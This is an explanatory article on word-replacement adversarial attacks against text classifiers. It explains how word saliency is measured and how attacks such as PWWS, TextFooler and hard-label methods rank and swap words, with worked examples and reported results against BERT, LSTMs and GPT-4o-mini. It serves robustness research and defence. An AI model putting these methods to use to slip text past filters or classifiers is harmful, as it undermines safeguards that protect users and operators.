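# Word saliency in adversarial text attacks and defences, and whether defending the most salient words is enough

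## What is a word-replacement attack?

A word-replacement attack makes a text classifier give the wrong label by replacing a few words of its input with near-synonyms. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Most are neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled examples. The attacker changes only the input text, not the classifier or its training, and edits it lightly enough that a human reader would still give it the original label. Someone could use such an attack to get a message past a spam filter. Researchers also attack their own classifiers to find out how much the labels depend on particular words.

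The network under attack is called the victim classifier. For a text x, it computes a probability P(y | x) for each label y and predicts the most probable label. The probabilities add up to one. An attacker therefore has to lower the true label's probability until another label is more probable, which with two labels happens when it falls below 50%. The edited text is an adversarial example if the classifier changes its label but a human reader would not.

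Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack called PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It chooses which words to replace partly by how strongly each one affects the classifier's output, and replacing one word can be enough to change the classification. In one example, they attacked a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, trained on IMDB film reviews. One review began "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange" and went on to recommend the film highly. The network rated it positive with a probability of 96.72%. When the attack replaced only "funny" with "laughable", the network rated the review negative with a probability of 74.78%, so the probability of "positive" fell to about 25%.

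PWWS takes its replacements from the lexical database WordNet, which lists "laughable" as a synonym of "funny", though most English speakers hear scorn in it. In this example, the rest of the review still makes the sentiment clear. The paper also gives a less convincing example, a news item reporting that South Korea's allies stayed calm after its scientists admitted to experiments in enriching uranium. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" moves the classifier's label from science and technology to world news, but many readers would have chosen world news even before the change. The definition depends heavily on its clause about the human reader, which a program cannot check.

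### The four parts of an attack

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) breaks an attack into four components: a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search.

The attack's goal defines what counts as success. Usually any wrong label will do, but in a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*). When there are only two labels, this distinction disappears because only one label can be wrong.

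The transformation supplies the allowed replacements for each word, which can come from WordNet. Word embeddings are another common source. They represent words as lists of numbers, with similarly used words close together, and the attacker takes a word's nearest neighbours as candidates. A third source is HowNet, a database that describes meanings by their smallest units.

Constraints then rule out candidates that would spoil the text. Ren and colleagues require that a replacement introduce no misspellings (a spell-checker would undo them), keep the grammar correct, and not significantly change the meaning. In practice, software has to judge this in place of a reader. It may require that the new word be the same part of speech as the old one, or that a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, give similar numbers before and after the change. These checks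 let some bad replacements through. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the sentence's meaning, and for that reason it changes single characters instead of replacing words.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how strict its rules are, so readers can learn very little about the attack or its victim from the rate alone. Yoo and colleagues ran the same search against BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, on Yelp reviews. The search changed the label of 39.5% of the texts with embedding neighbours and a tight similarity filter, 63.2% with WordNet synonyms and a different filter, and 93.2% with HowNet.

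### Why an attacker has to search

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T allowed replacements. Each position then offers T + 1 choices, the original word or one of its replacements, and the choices multiply across positions. Taking away the one combination that leaves everything as it was, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

A 20-word text with 5 possible replacements for each word has 6^20 − 1 = 3,656,158,440,062,975 altered versions. Twenty words is a short text, about the average length in one standard collection of film-review snippets. An attacker testing a thousand versions a second on the classifier would need more than 100,000 years to try them all.

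There are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to replace one word in this text, 190 × 25 = 4,750 ways to replace two, and 1,140 × 125 = 142,500 ways to replace three. An attacker can easily test every one-word change, but if none is enough, the attacker must search thousands or millions of combinations for one that works.

A greedy search deals with this by testing every one-word change, keeping the most damaging one, and repeating the process on the new text. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with W² × T, which is 2,000 for the example. Many attacks reduce this to W × T by first estimating how much each word matters to the classifier's answer, most often by its saliency, and then replacing words in order of importance. On the Yelp reviews, with embedding neighbours, Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 810 queries per text for the greedy search and 187 for a ranking that estimated each word's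 importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token. The greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the texts and the ranking on 33.2%. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best of them, reached 47.2% but took over 20,000 queries per text.

### What the attacker can see

These searches assume that the attacker can watch the probabilities move. Some attackers see more than that and some see less.

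In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. One gradient computation gives information about every word. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts and see the output. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, divide black-box attacks by what the classifier returns. Soft-label attacks use the probability of each label, while hard-label attacks have only the winning label, which is all that most commercial services return.

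In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so they cannot tell whether a replacement that leaves the label unchanged has brought the text closer to a wrong answer. The attacker therefore usually starts by replacing words at random until the label changes, even if the text reads badly. They then restore original words and try closer synonyms as long as the label stays wrong. Guo and colleagues propose an attack that also counts how often a change at each position has coincided with a changed label, and favours the positions with high counts.

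Hiding the probabilities seems to protect a classifier very little. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews with at most 150 queries per text. Their hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted label, flipped 94.6% of the labels. TextFooler, a 2020 soft-label attack that ranks words by importance, flipped 73.2%. The comparison is probably not quite fair to TextFooler, which normally discards candidates that fail a sentence-similarity filter. Still, the hard-label attack changed about 12% of the words, compared with 15% for TextFooler.

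An attacker can even search without querying the victim classifier, by building adversarial examples against a substitute and then sending them to the victim in the hope that they transfer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) is an attack of this kind, tested on commercial services as well as laboratory models.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attacker manages to change. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly once the attacker has done their work. If the attacker bothers only with texts that the classifier got right in the first place, the two are tied together:

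accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier had an accuracy of 0.780, a TextFooler success rate of 0.667, and an accuracy under attack of 0.260, which matches 0.780 × (1 − 0.667).

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, instead count every wrong answer on an attacked text as a success, even if the model also got the original wrong. They report that PWWS succeeded 79.63% of the time against LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on a fact-checking dataset. The model was right on only 51.76% of the original texts and 20.37% of the attacked ones. If both accuracies refer to the same texts, the attack turned about 61% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

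Attacks are also measured by their replacement rate and query count. The replacement rate is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the text. A 14% rate means about three replaced words in a 20-word snippet, and a 4% rate means about nine in a 215-word review. The higher the rate, the less likely the text is to read as it did before. The query count is the number of texts the attacker sends to the victim for each attack. Queries to a commercial service cost money, and Guo and colleagues point out that sending many nearly identical texts can expose the attacker.

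### Kinds of defence

The survey by Goyal and colleagues covers many defences, and most of those against word replacement rest on one of a few ideas. Developers can train the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. They can put a detector in front of the classifier to block or flag texts that appear to have been tampered with. Correction tries to restore the likely original words before the classifier sees the text. Randomisation means classifying many copies of the text, each with some words masked or swapped at random, and using the most common label, since a carefully chosen replacement may not survive in most of the copies.

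Certification aims at a proof. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) state the requirement in the same form. Let S(w) be the set of allowed replacements for the word w, here its nearest neighbours among the word embeddings within a fixed distance. Let S_adv(x) be the set of all texts that result when each word of x either stays or gives way to a member of its own set. The classifier f is certifiably robust on x, whose true label is y, if

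f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S_adv(x).

For the 20-word example, the proof must cover all 3.7 quadrillion texts without listing them. It does not cover synonyms outside S(w). Some certificates limit the number of changed words instead. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with randomisation. It uses the votes over many altered copies to calculate, at a stated level of statistical confidence, how many words an attacker could change without overturning the majority.

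### Large language models as victims

Much of the research on these attacks dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. Large language models now do much of this work by answering a prompt that asks for a label, and training on so much text might make them less sensitive to synonym replacement.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with attackers who could see only its labels. The attackers changed its label on 71.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries per text, and on 50.7% of longer Yelp reviews with 200. With the same numbers of queries, they changed BERT's label on 90.7% and 97.1%, so GPT-4o-mini, the larger model, was more resistant. They also had to replace more of the words to change its label, between 20% and 35% depending on the attack and the dataset.

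The same study asked ten volunteers to label altered reviews, though these had been made to fool BERT, not GPT-4o-mini. On short reviews, the volunteers gave the original label only 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack. On long IMDB reviews, they gave it 87% to 91% of the time for four of the five attacks. Some of the successes against GPT-4o-mini are therefore probably texts whose meaning had changed, which would put the true rate of adversarial examples on short reviews below 71.7%, though nobody has measured how far below.

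Larger models do not seem to be consistently harder to fool. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes word-replacement attacks on models that answer multiple-choice questions, and in several runs the largest model in a family lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of one reward model, a network that scores the answers of other models. The middle size, with three billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool. All of these models are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026, and whether size makes those systems harder to fool is an open question.

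Small models are also still in use. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) studies cascades, in which a cheap model handles the easy queries and a decision module, often a small language model itself, passes the hard ones to an expensive model. If the cheap model makes an error and the decision module doesn't catch it, the expensive model never receives the text. The paper's attack appends a string of characters and replaces no words, but the weak point it exploits is the small model at the front of the cascade.

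The older attacks also remain the standard test for new defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests with TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack, TextBugger, and lists more than a dozen papers since 2022 to support that choice. All three attacks start by identifying the words that most affect the classifier's prediction.

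## How is the saliency of a word measured?

The saliency of a word is the drop in a label's probability when a neutral token takes the word's place. A neutral token is a stand-in meant to carry no information. Ren and colleagues use the unknown-word token, which a classifier receives whenever a word is missing from its vocabulary. For a text x with the true label y, the saliency of the word w_i at position i is

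S(x, w_i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂_i),

where x̂_i is the text x with the unknown token in place of w_i.

S lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, the classifier gives the label a lower probability without the word, so the word supported the label. If it is near zero, the probability is almost the same without the word. If it is negative, the probability is higher without the word, so the word counted against the label.

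Suppose a classifier gives the snippet "a dull plot but superb acting" an 80% probability of being positive. To measure saliency, an attacker sends the snippet six more times, each time with a different word blanked out. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Word blanked out | P(positive) | S |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| plot | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.10 |
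| superb | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| acting | 0.76 | 0.04 |

An importance ranking would put "superb" first and "but" second. Although "but" expresses no opinion, it signals to a reader that the praise outweighs the complaint, and a classifier may have learned this too.

### Where the measure comes from

Attackers took the idea of saliency from research on explaining classifiers. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased whole words, single numbers in a word's embedding, and units inside a network, and observed how the network's output changed. To erase a number, they set it to zero.

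Their score uses the loss L = −log P(y | x), which is zero when the network is certain of the right label and grows as the probability falls. The importance of a word w is the relative change in the loss, averaged over the texts that contain it:

I(w) = average of [L(x without w) − L(x)] / L(x).

The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give helpful words negative scores, but the reported scores match the order shown here.

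Within one text, I and S rank the words identically, because L(x) is fixed and the loss rises whenever the probability falls. Across texts, the two measures can differ greatly. A fall in probability from 99% to 35% gives an S of 0.64 and an I of about 103, while a fall from 60% to 35% gives an S of 0.25 and an I of about 1. The values of I are so far apart because the initial loss was almost zero in the first case and much larger in the second.

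Li, Monroe and Jurafsky compared three networks trained on the same film reviews. The word "disaster" scored 3.7 in a bidirectional LSTM and 0.02 in a simpler recurrent network. Saliency therefore depends on the classifier as well as the text, so a ranking of words made for one classifier may not apply to another.

They used negative scores to find out why a network makes mistakes. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive snippet, "bonehead" scored −0.82. In a negative review containing the words "i should be enjoying this", "enjoying" scored −0.81. In both cases, the network gave too much weight to the word's usual sentiment and too little to its context.

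They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every set would take too long, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove from hotel reviews. They acknowledged that this is close to an attack, though removing words explains a decision without preserving the text's meaning. According to Ren and colleagues, a 2017 attack by Samanta and Mehta sorted words by saliency before replacing them. PWWS combines saliency with the effect of the actual replacement.

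### Deleting or masking the word

An attacker can also delete the word and close the gap. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, does this and uses two formulas. Let x∖w_i be the text without w_i. If the classifier still predicts y, the score is the ordinary drop:

I(w_i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x∖w_i).

If the deletion changes the predicted label to y′, the score also includes the new label's gain:

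I(w_i) = [P(y | x) − P(y | x∖w_i)] + [P(y′ | x∖w_i) − P(y′ | x)].

Suppose that deleting "superb" in the example has the same effect as blanking it out. The probability of "positive" falls by 0.50 and that of "negative" rises by 0.50, so the score is 1.00 instead of 0.50. With two labels, however, the second formula never changes the ranking, because a deletion that changes the label pushes the true label's probability below 50% and so already causes a larger drop than any deletion that doesn't.

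With three labels, plain saliency and TextFooler can rank words differently. Suppose a text's label probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, and the first label is true. Deleting one word changes them to 34%, 33% and 33%, so that word scores 0.06 under both measures. Deleting another changes them to 36%, 42% and 22%, which makes the second label the most likely. Plain saliency counts only the true label's fall of 0.04 and ranks this word below the first. TextFooler adds the second label's rise of 0.07, for a score of 0.11, and ranks it above.

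TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, kept them when attacking classifiers for Indian languages. They had no reliable stop-word lists for many of these languages and found that stop words were often crucial to a correct prediction.

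A third option is the mask token, the marker that stands for a hidden word while BERT learns to predict missing words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) puts it in place of each word in turn and measures the drop in the true label's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. This can miss a change that S would detect. If the true label has a logit of 2 and the only other label has a logit of 0, the true label's probability is 88%. If masking a word raises the other logit to 1 and leaves the true label's at 2, that probability falls to 73%, but the word's BERT-Attack score is zero.

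The choice of token is independent of the choice of formula. Ghosh and colleagues use the mask token with TextFooler's two-part score, while *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) uses the same score with an unknown-word token.

All these variants require the attacker to see the model's score for each label. They also take n + 1 queries for a text of n words, one for the original and one for each altered copy. On IMDB reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per text against BERT, so ranking the words took roughly a fifth of them. BERT-Attack needed 454, so ranking took nearly half.

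Updating the ranking during an attack takes more computation. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, recompute the saliency of the remaining words after every replacement, because each replacement changes the text the old scores were based on. For a 20-word text and three replacements, that means testing 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 blanked-out copies instead of 20.

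### Estimating saliency from gradients

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the saliency of every word at once. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, take the gradient of the label's probability with respect to each word's embedding e_i, then multiply it by the embedding, number by number, and add up the products:

S(x, w_i) ≈ e_i · ∂P(y | x)/∂e_i.

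Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding gives a linear estimate of how much the probability would drop if an all-zero embedding replaced the word. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Feng and colleagues report that this method selected the same words for removal as testing each word separately.

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a defence that uses saliency to detect altered texts, also computes a plain gradient score, which averages the gradient over the numbers in the embedding without multiplying by them. This score can differ from the one that multiplies by the embedding, even though both use the same gradient. For example, if a word's embedding is (1, −1) and its gradient is (0.3, −0.3), the plain average is zero, while the product with the embedding is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

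Both scores rely on the slope at a single point, and a network's output rarely follows a straight line. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the slopes along the path from a neutral embedding to the real one. With zero as the neutral embedding, the score is

IG(w_i) = e_i · ∫₀¹ [∂P(y | x)/∂e_i at αe_i] dα,

where α runs from 0, the neutral embedding, to 1, the real one. In the version that Shen and colleagues write down, only one word's embedding moves. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is then exactly the saliency S with an all-zero neutral token, apart from a constant factor if the program averages the products instead of adding them. More commonly, all the embeddings move from zero together. One run then scores every word, and the scores add up to the difference in probability between the real text and a blank one. The two versions can rank words differently,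 because in the second a word's score depends on how much of the other words is present at each point along the path.

| Measure | Access | Cost for n words |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token, deletion or mask token | Scores for each label | n + 1 queries |
| Plain gradient, or gradient times embedding | Network parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, all words moving together | Network parameters | One forward and one backward pass for each step along the path |
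| Integrated gradients, one word moving at a time | Network parameters | The same, multiplied by n |

### How the hole affects the score

A classifier learns from complete texts, so a text missing a word is unlike its training data. The probability may drop because the word's information is lost or because the remaining text is unusual, and the saliency score S does not distinguish these causes. The classifier can also make the opposite error and stay confident when the remaining text no longer supports any answer.

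Feng and colleagues demonstrated this second failure by repeatedly removing the least important word for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. They tested networks that answered questions about a passage, answered questions about a picture, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. On average, about two words of the question or sentence were left. For example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers answering questions about a passage scored 81 out of 100 with the full questions and 32 with the shortened ones, while the networks, by construction, gave the same answers to both.

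A low saliency score therefore does not mean that a reader could do without the word. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score, though a reader needs it to know which team the question is about. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the measure, which correctly showed that the network was not using the word. This is less of a problem for an attacker, who wants to know which words the network does not use, than for someone seeking an explanation of the answer.

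Instability is a problem for both. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only the least important word had been removed between them. A ranking computed once at the start of an attack may therefore be out of date after the first replacement, which supports Meng and Wattenhofer's decision to recompute it. However, these experiments used networks from before BERT, and none of the three tasks was sentiment or topic classification.

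Some ways of removing a word disturb the classifier more than others. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several on BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, including deleting the word, replacing it with the mask token, and using an attention mask to stop the network from reading it. If two methods remove the same share of the words but leave the classifier with different accuracies, the difference must come from how they remove them. Training the classifier on texts with words removed made such texts much less foreign to it with every method. A developer can do this before measuring saliency, but an attacker has to use the victim classifier as it is.

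Another remedy is to fill the hole with plausible words. A language model proposes replacements v with probabilities q(v), and the score becomes

P(y | x) − Σ_v q(v) P(y | x with v in place of w_i).

*Double Trouble* (2021) identifies a flaw in this idea. If the surrounding words make the original word easy to guess, the language model mostly puts it back. For example, if the model gives the original word a probability of 99%, the other candidates share a weight of only 1%. Putting the original word back changes nothing, so the score cannot exceed 0.01, however much the classifier relies on the word.

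In the same experiments, filling the gap left by a single deleted word did not improve on leaving it empty. Filling gaps helped more with LIME, which explains a classifier's decision by deleting many words at a time and fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Most texts probably remain natural enough with one word missing for the score to be useful, but scores from texts with many missing words are much less reliable. For an attacker, even a perfect way of removing a word would only approximate the effect of the attack, which replaces the word with a synonym.

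Leave-one-out deletion is still in use. In *AISA*, Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) use it to see which words support a classifier's most probable label for a workplace accident report, and they describe the analysis as purely exploratory.

### When the classifier returns only a label

Without probabilities, an attacker can learn only whether blanking out a word changes the label. In the example, blanking out "superb" changes it, and the other five words tie at zero, even though blanking out "but" lowered the probability by ten percentage points. A long review with many opinion words may have no single word that changes the label when blanked out, which leaves the attacker with no ranking.

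The attacker can instead estimate saliency on a different model. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack, E2A, that trains a substitute model on texts from a similar field and takes the importance scores from it. E2A was designed to reduce queries, but its ranking step also works without the victim's probabilities. Lv and colleagues caution that its success may depend heavily on which texts the substitute is trained on and how well it is trained. The position counts in the hard-label attack by Guo and colleagues need no substitute, but the attacker has to send queries to the victim before the counts become informative.

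## How does PWWS use saliency to choose which words to replace?

Ren and colleagues' PWWS gives each word a score that combines its saliency, meaning how much the classifier relies on it, with how much its best replacement lowers the probability of the correct label. It replaces the highest-scoring words first. The second measurement is needed because replacing a salient word doesn't always change the prediction much. For example, a film-review classifier may rely heavily on "superb" but treat "excellent" almost the same way, so swapping one for the other would have little effect.

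### Finding the best replacement for each word

The attack first collects a set of candidate replacements L_i for each word w_i. Most are WordNet synonyms, and the set includes synonyms for every sense of the word, not just the sense it has in the text. In the paper's examples, a police chief becomes a police "headman" and a good offer becomes an "unspoilt" one.

If the word is a named entity, such as a person, a place or a number, the attack adds one more candidate of the same type. It chooses the most frequent entity among those typical of the other labels, on the theory that the classifier associates it with a wrong label. For negative film reviews, the substitute number is 7, the most frequent number in positive reviews. One reviewer wrote "i gave this movie 1/10! cause that was the lowest". The attack put a 7 into the rating, and the network went from about 82% confidence in "negative"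 to about 90% in "positive".

Ren and colleagues consider such swaps a slight change in meaning, which is hard to accept when the swap changes a rating. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports another failure of the rule. In a favourable review that praised the music of Nusrat Fateh Ali Khan, PWWS replaced parts of his name with "BAD", probably because the software that recognises names had mistaken a word in capitals for a name.

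The attack then tests every candidate by sending the classifier the original text with only that word changed. It keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability most, written w_i*. If x_i* is the original text with w_i* in place of w_i, the replacement effect is

ΔP*_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x_i*).

A word without candidates stays as it is.

### Scoring and ordering the words

The attack also measures each word's saliency S_i with the unknown-word token. The score that decides the order is

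H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP*_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k).

The softmax turns the saliencies, some of which may be negative, into positive weights that add up to one. The attack sorts the words by H from highest to lowest and replaces the first word with its w_i*. If the label stays the same, it keeps that replacement and goes on to the next word. It stops when the label changes, and fails if it runs out of words.

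PWWS computes every score once, on the original text. When it reaches the third word, it has already changed two others, but that word's rank and synonym still come from the original text. The attack by Meng and Wattenhofer recomputes saliency after each replacement to avoid this. PWWS also never undoes a replacement, even if a later one makes it unnecessary.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights to a constant of 0.5, and converts the total z into a probability:

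P(positive) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the text "a superb film", "superb" has a weight of 1.5, and "a" and "film" have weights of 0. For this text, z is 2.0 and P(positive) is 0.881. The only candidate to replace "superb" is "excellent", which has a weight of 1.4. The only candidate to replace "film" is "flick", which has a weight of −2.5, perhaps because the reviewers in the training data mostly used it for films they disliked. "A" has no candidates, and the unknown-word token has a weight of 0.

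| Word | P when blanked out | S | Best replacement | P after replacement | ΔP* | Softmax weight | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.881 | 0 | none | – | – | 0.304 | – |
| superb | 0.622 | 0.258 | excellent | 0.870 | 0.011 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| film | 0.881 | 0 | flick | 0.378 | 0.503 | 0.304 | 0.153 |

PWWS replaces "film" first. This lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.378, which changes the label, so the attack ends after one replacement. An attacker who ranked words by saliency alone would start with "superb". Changing it to "excellent" leaves the probability at 0.870, so the attacker would also have to replace "film", which lowers the probability to 0.354.

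This attack depends on replacing "film", which has a saliency of zero, with "flick". Blanking out "film" has no effect because the classifier gives it no weight, but the classifier does give weight to "flick". Saliency measures the effect of removing the original word, so an attacker also needs to know the effect of adding its replacement.

### How much the saliency term counts

In the example, the replacement effect of "film" is about 46 times that of "superb". To put "superb" first, its softmax weight would have to be more than 46 times as large, which is impossible. The ratio of two weights is

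softmax(S)_i / softmax(S)_j = e^(S_i − S_j).

For two words in the same text, both saliencies start from the same P(y | x), so their difference is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The ratio of their softmax weights is therefore at most e, or about 2.7. Most gaps are much smaller, and a gap of 0.1 in saliency changes the relative weight by only about 10%. Replacement effects easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so the order mostly follows ΔP*, and saliency affects it mainly when the ΔP* values are close.

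The softmax causes this. Yoo and colleagues summarise the score as the change from substituting the unknown token multiplied by the largest change from a replacement word, without mentioning a softmax. If PWWS used that plain product, "film" would score 0 × 0.503 = 0 and "superb" about 0.003, so the attack would start with the wrong word.

Saliency can also make the order worse. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. The best replacement for word A lowers this to 45%, which changes the label, and A's saliency is 0.05. The best replacement for word B lowers it only to 55%, but B's saliency is 0.50. Replacing B has a smaller effect, 0.35 against 0.45, but B's weight is e^0.45, or about 1.57, times as large, so its H is about 22% higher. PWWS therefore replaces B first, fails to change the label, and then replaces A too. Replacing A alone would have been enough,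 and PWWS had already tested that text while computing the scores.

The original experiments don't clearly show whether the saliency term helps on balance. Ren and colleagues found PWWS more effective than an attack that orders words by saliency alone, but they did not compare it with one that orders words by ΔP* alone.

### Cost, and the version in TextAttack

For a text of n words with T candidates each, PWWS makes 1 + n + nT queries before it replaces anything. With 20 words and 5 candidates each, that is 121 queries, plus up to 20 more as it replaces the words. Ranking the words by saliency alone takes 21 queries, and the attacker then tests candidates only for the words they reach in that ranking.

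The difference grows with the number of candidates. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with candidates from WordNet, PWWS averaged 395 queries and the unknown-token ranking 232. With the longer lists from HowNet, the averages were 1,300 and 344. The greedy search, which tests all remaining replacements again after every change, averaged 1,480 queries with WordNet and 3,668 with HowNet. But PWWS loses its advantage over the greedy search on short film-review snippets, where it took 71 queries with WordNet candidates and the greedy search took 69. The first round of a greedy search consists of the same tests that PWWS needs for ΔP*, and on a short text the attack often ends after a round or two. PWWS also needs queries to compute the saliencies.

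Yoo and colleagues ran these tests with TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks whose version of PWWS differs from the original. It never replaces stop words, and it leaves out named-entity candidates because an attacker would need the full dataset and its true labels to find them. In the search that Yoo and colleagues describe, the attack also picks the best candidate for each word when it reaches that word, instead of keeping the one it chose on the original text.

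TextAttack's code also computes the score slightly differently. It multiplies the softmax weight by 1 − P(y | x_i*), the combined probability of the wrong labels after the replacement. This equals ΔP*_i plus 1 − P(y | x), which is the same for every word. If the classifier is almost certain of the true label, the added term is close to zero and the two versions give nearly the same scores. When the classifier is less certain, the term makes the replacement effects differ less in relative terms, so saliency has more influence on the ranking.

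For example, suppose a text has P(y | x) = 0.6, one word has S = 0 and ΔP* = 0.08, and another has S = 0.1 and ΔP* = 0.05. The original score ranks the first word higher, since 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 1.105 = 0.055. The library's score ranks the second higher, since 0.45 × 1.105 = 0.497 is more than 0.48. Results reported for "PWWS" in two papers may therefore come from somewhat different attacks.

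### Results on six classifiers

Ren and colleagues attacked six networks trained on three datasets: IMDB film reviews with two labels, AG's News with four, and questions from Yahoo! Answers with ten. Some of the networks were LSTMs and the others were convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words or characters. The researchers generated 2,000 adversarial examples with each attack.

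| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy under PWWS | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Word CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG's News | Character CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| AG's News | Word CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Word CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 25.43% |

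The PWWS paper summarises these results as average falls in accuracy of 81.05 percentage points on IMDB, 33.62 on AG's News and 38.65 on Yahoo! Answers. The IMDB figure is the fall for the word-based CNN alone, and the average for the two IMDB networks is 81.96.

PWWS was much less effective on the datasets with more labels, even though it replaced a far larger share of the words. This may be partly because, with two labels, the attack succeeds once the true label's probability falls below 50%, whereas with four labels the true label can still be the most probable at 30%. Length probably matters too, since a long review offers many more words to choose from than a short news item.

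PWWS replaces so many words in the Yahoo! Answers texts that the results are doubtful as adversarial examples. In one text, "My Little Pony" becomes "My Little Jigger" and "Car boot sale" becomes "Railroad rush sale". The network's confidence was 10.04% for the original label and 10.01% for the new one. An even split across the ten labels would give each 10%, so the network barely favoured any label to begin with.

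Yang and colleagues reproduced the 2019 IMDB result more closely than the others. They attacked a word CNN with the same number and size of filters as the 2019 network and almost the same original accuracy. After PWWS attacked with no limit on the number of replacements, the network misclassified 94.60% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 94.50% in 2019. On AG's News, it misclassified 85.48% of the texts after the attack, compared with 43.28% in 2019. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the 2019 figure probably understates how often PWWS can fool news classifiers. The Yahoo! Answers results are even harder to compare, because their word CNN classified only 71.21% of the unaltered questions correctly, compared with 96.01% for the 2019 network.

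### Human readers

To test whether people would notice the changes, Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used three groups of texts, each mixing 100 originals with their altered versions. The workers labelled each text and rated from 1 to 5 how likely a machine was to have modified it.

| Texts | Classifier accuracy, original → altered | Human accuracy, original → altered | Suspicion score, original → altered |
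|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 99% → 22% | 98% → 93% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 86% → 12% | 93% → 88% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG's News, character CNN | 81% → 69% | 63.9% → 58% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

On the film reviews, the workers' accuracy fell by five points, while the classifiers' fell by more than seventy. This is good evidence that most of the altered reviews kept their overall sentiment, though it comes from only 200 reviews and six people. It is weaker evidence that the changes were hard to spot, because the suspicion score rose in every group, most for the word CNN's reviews. A reader can also label a review correctly after a replacement has changed the meaning of one sentence, since a long review usually has plenty of other evidence of its sentiment.

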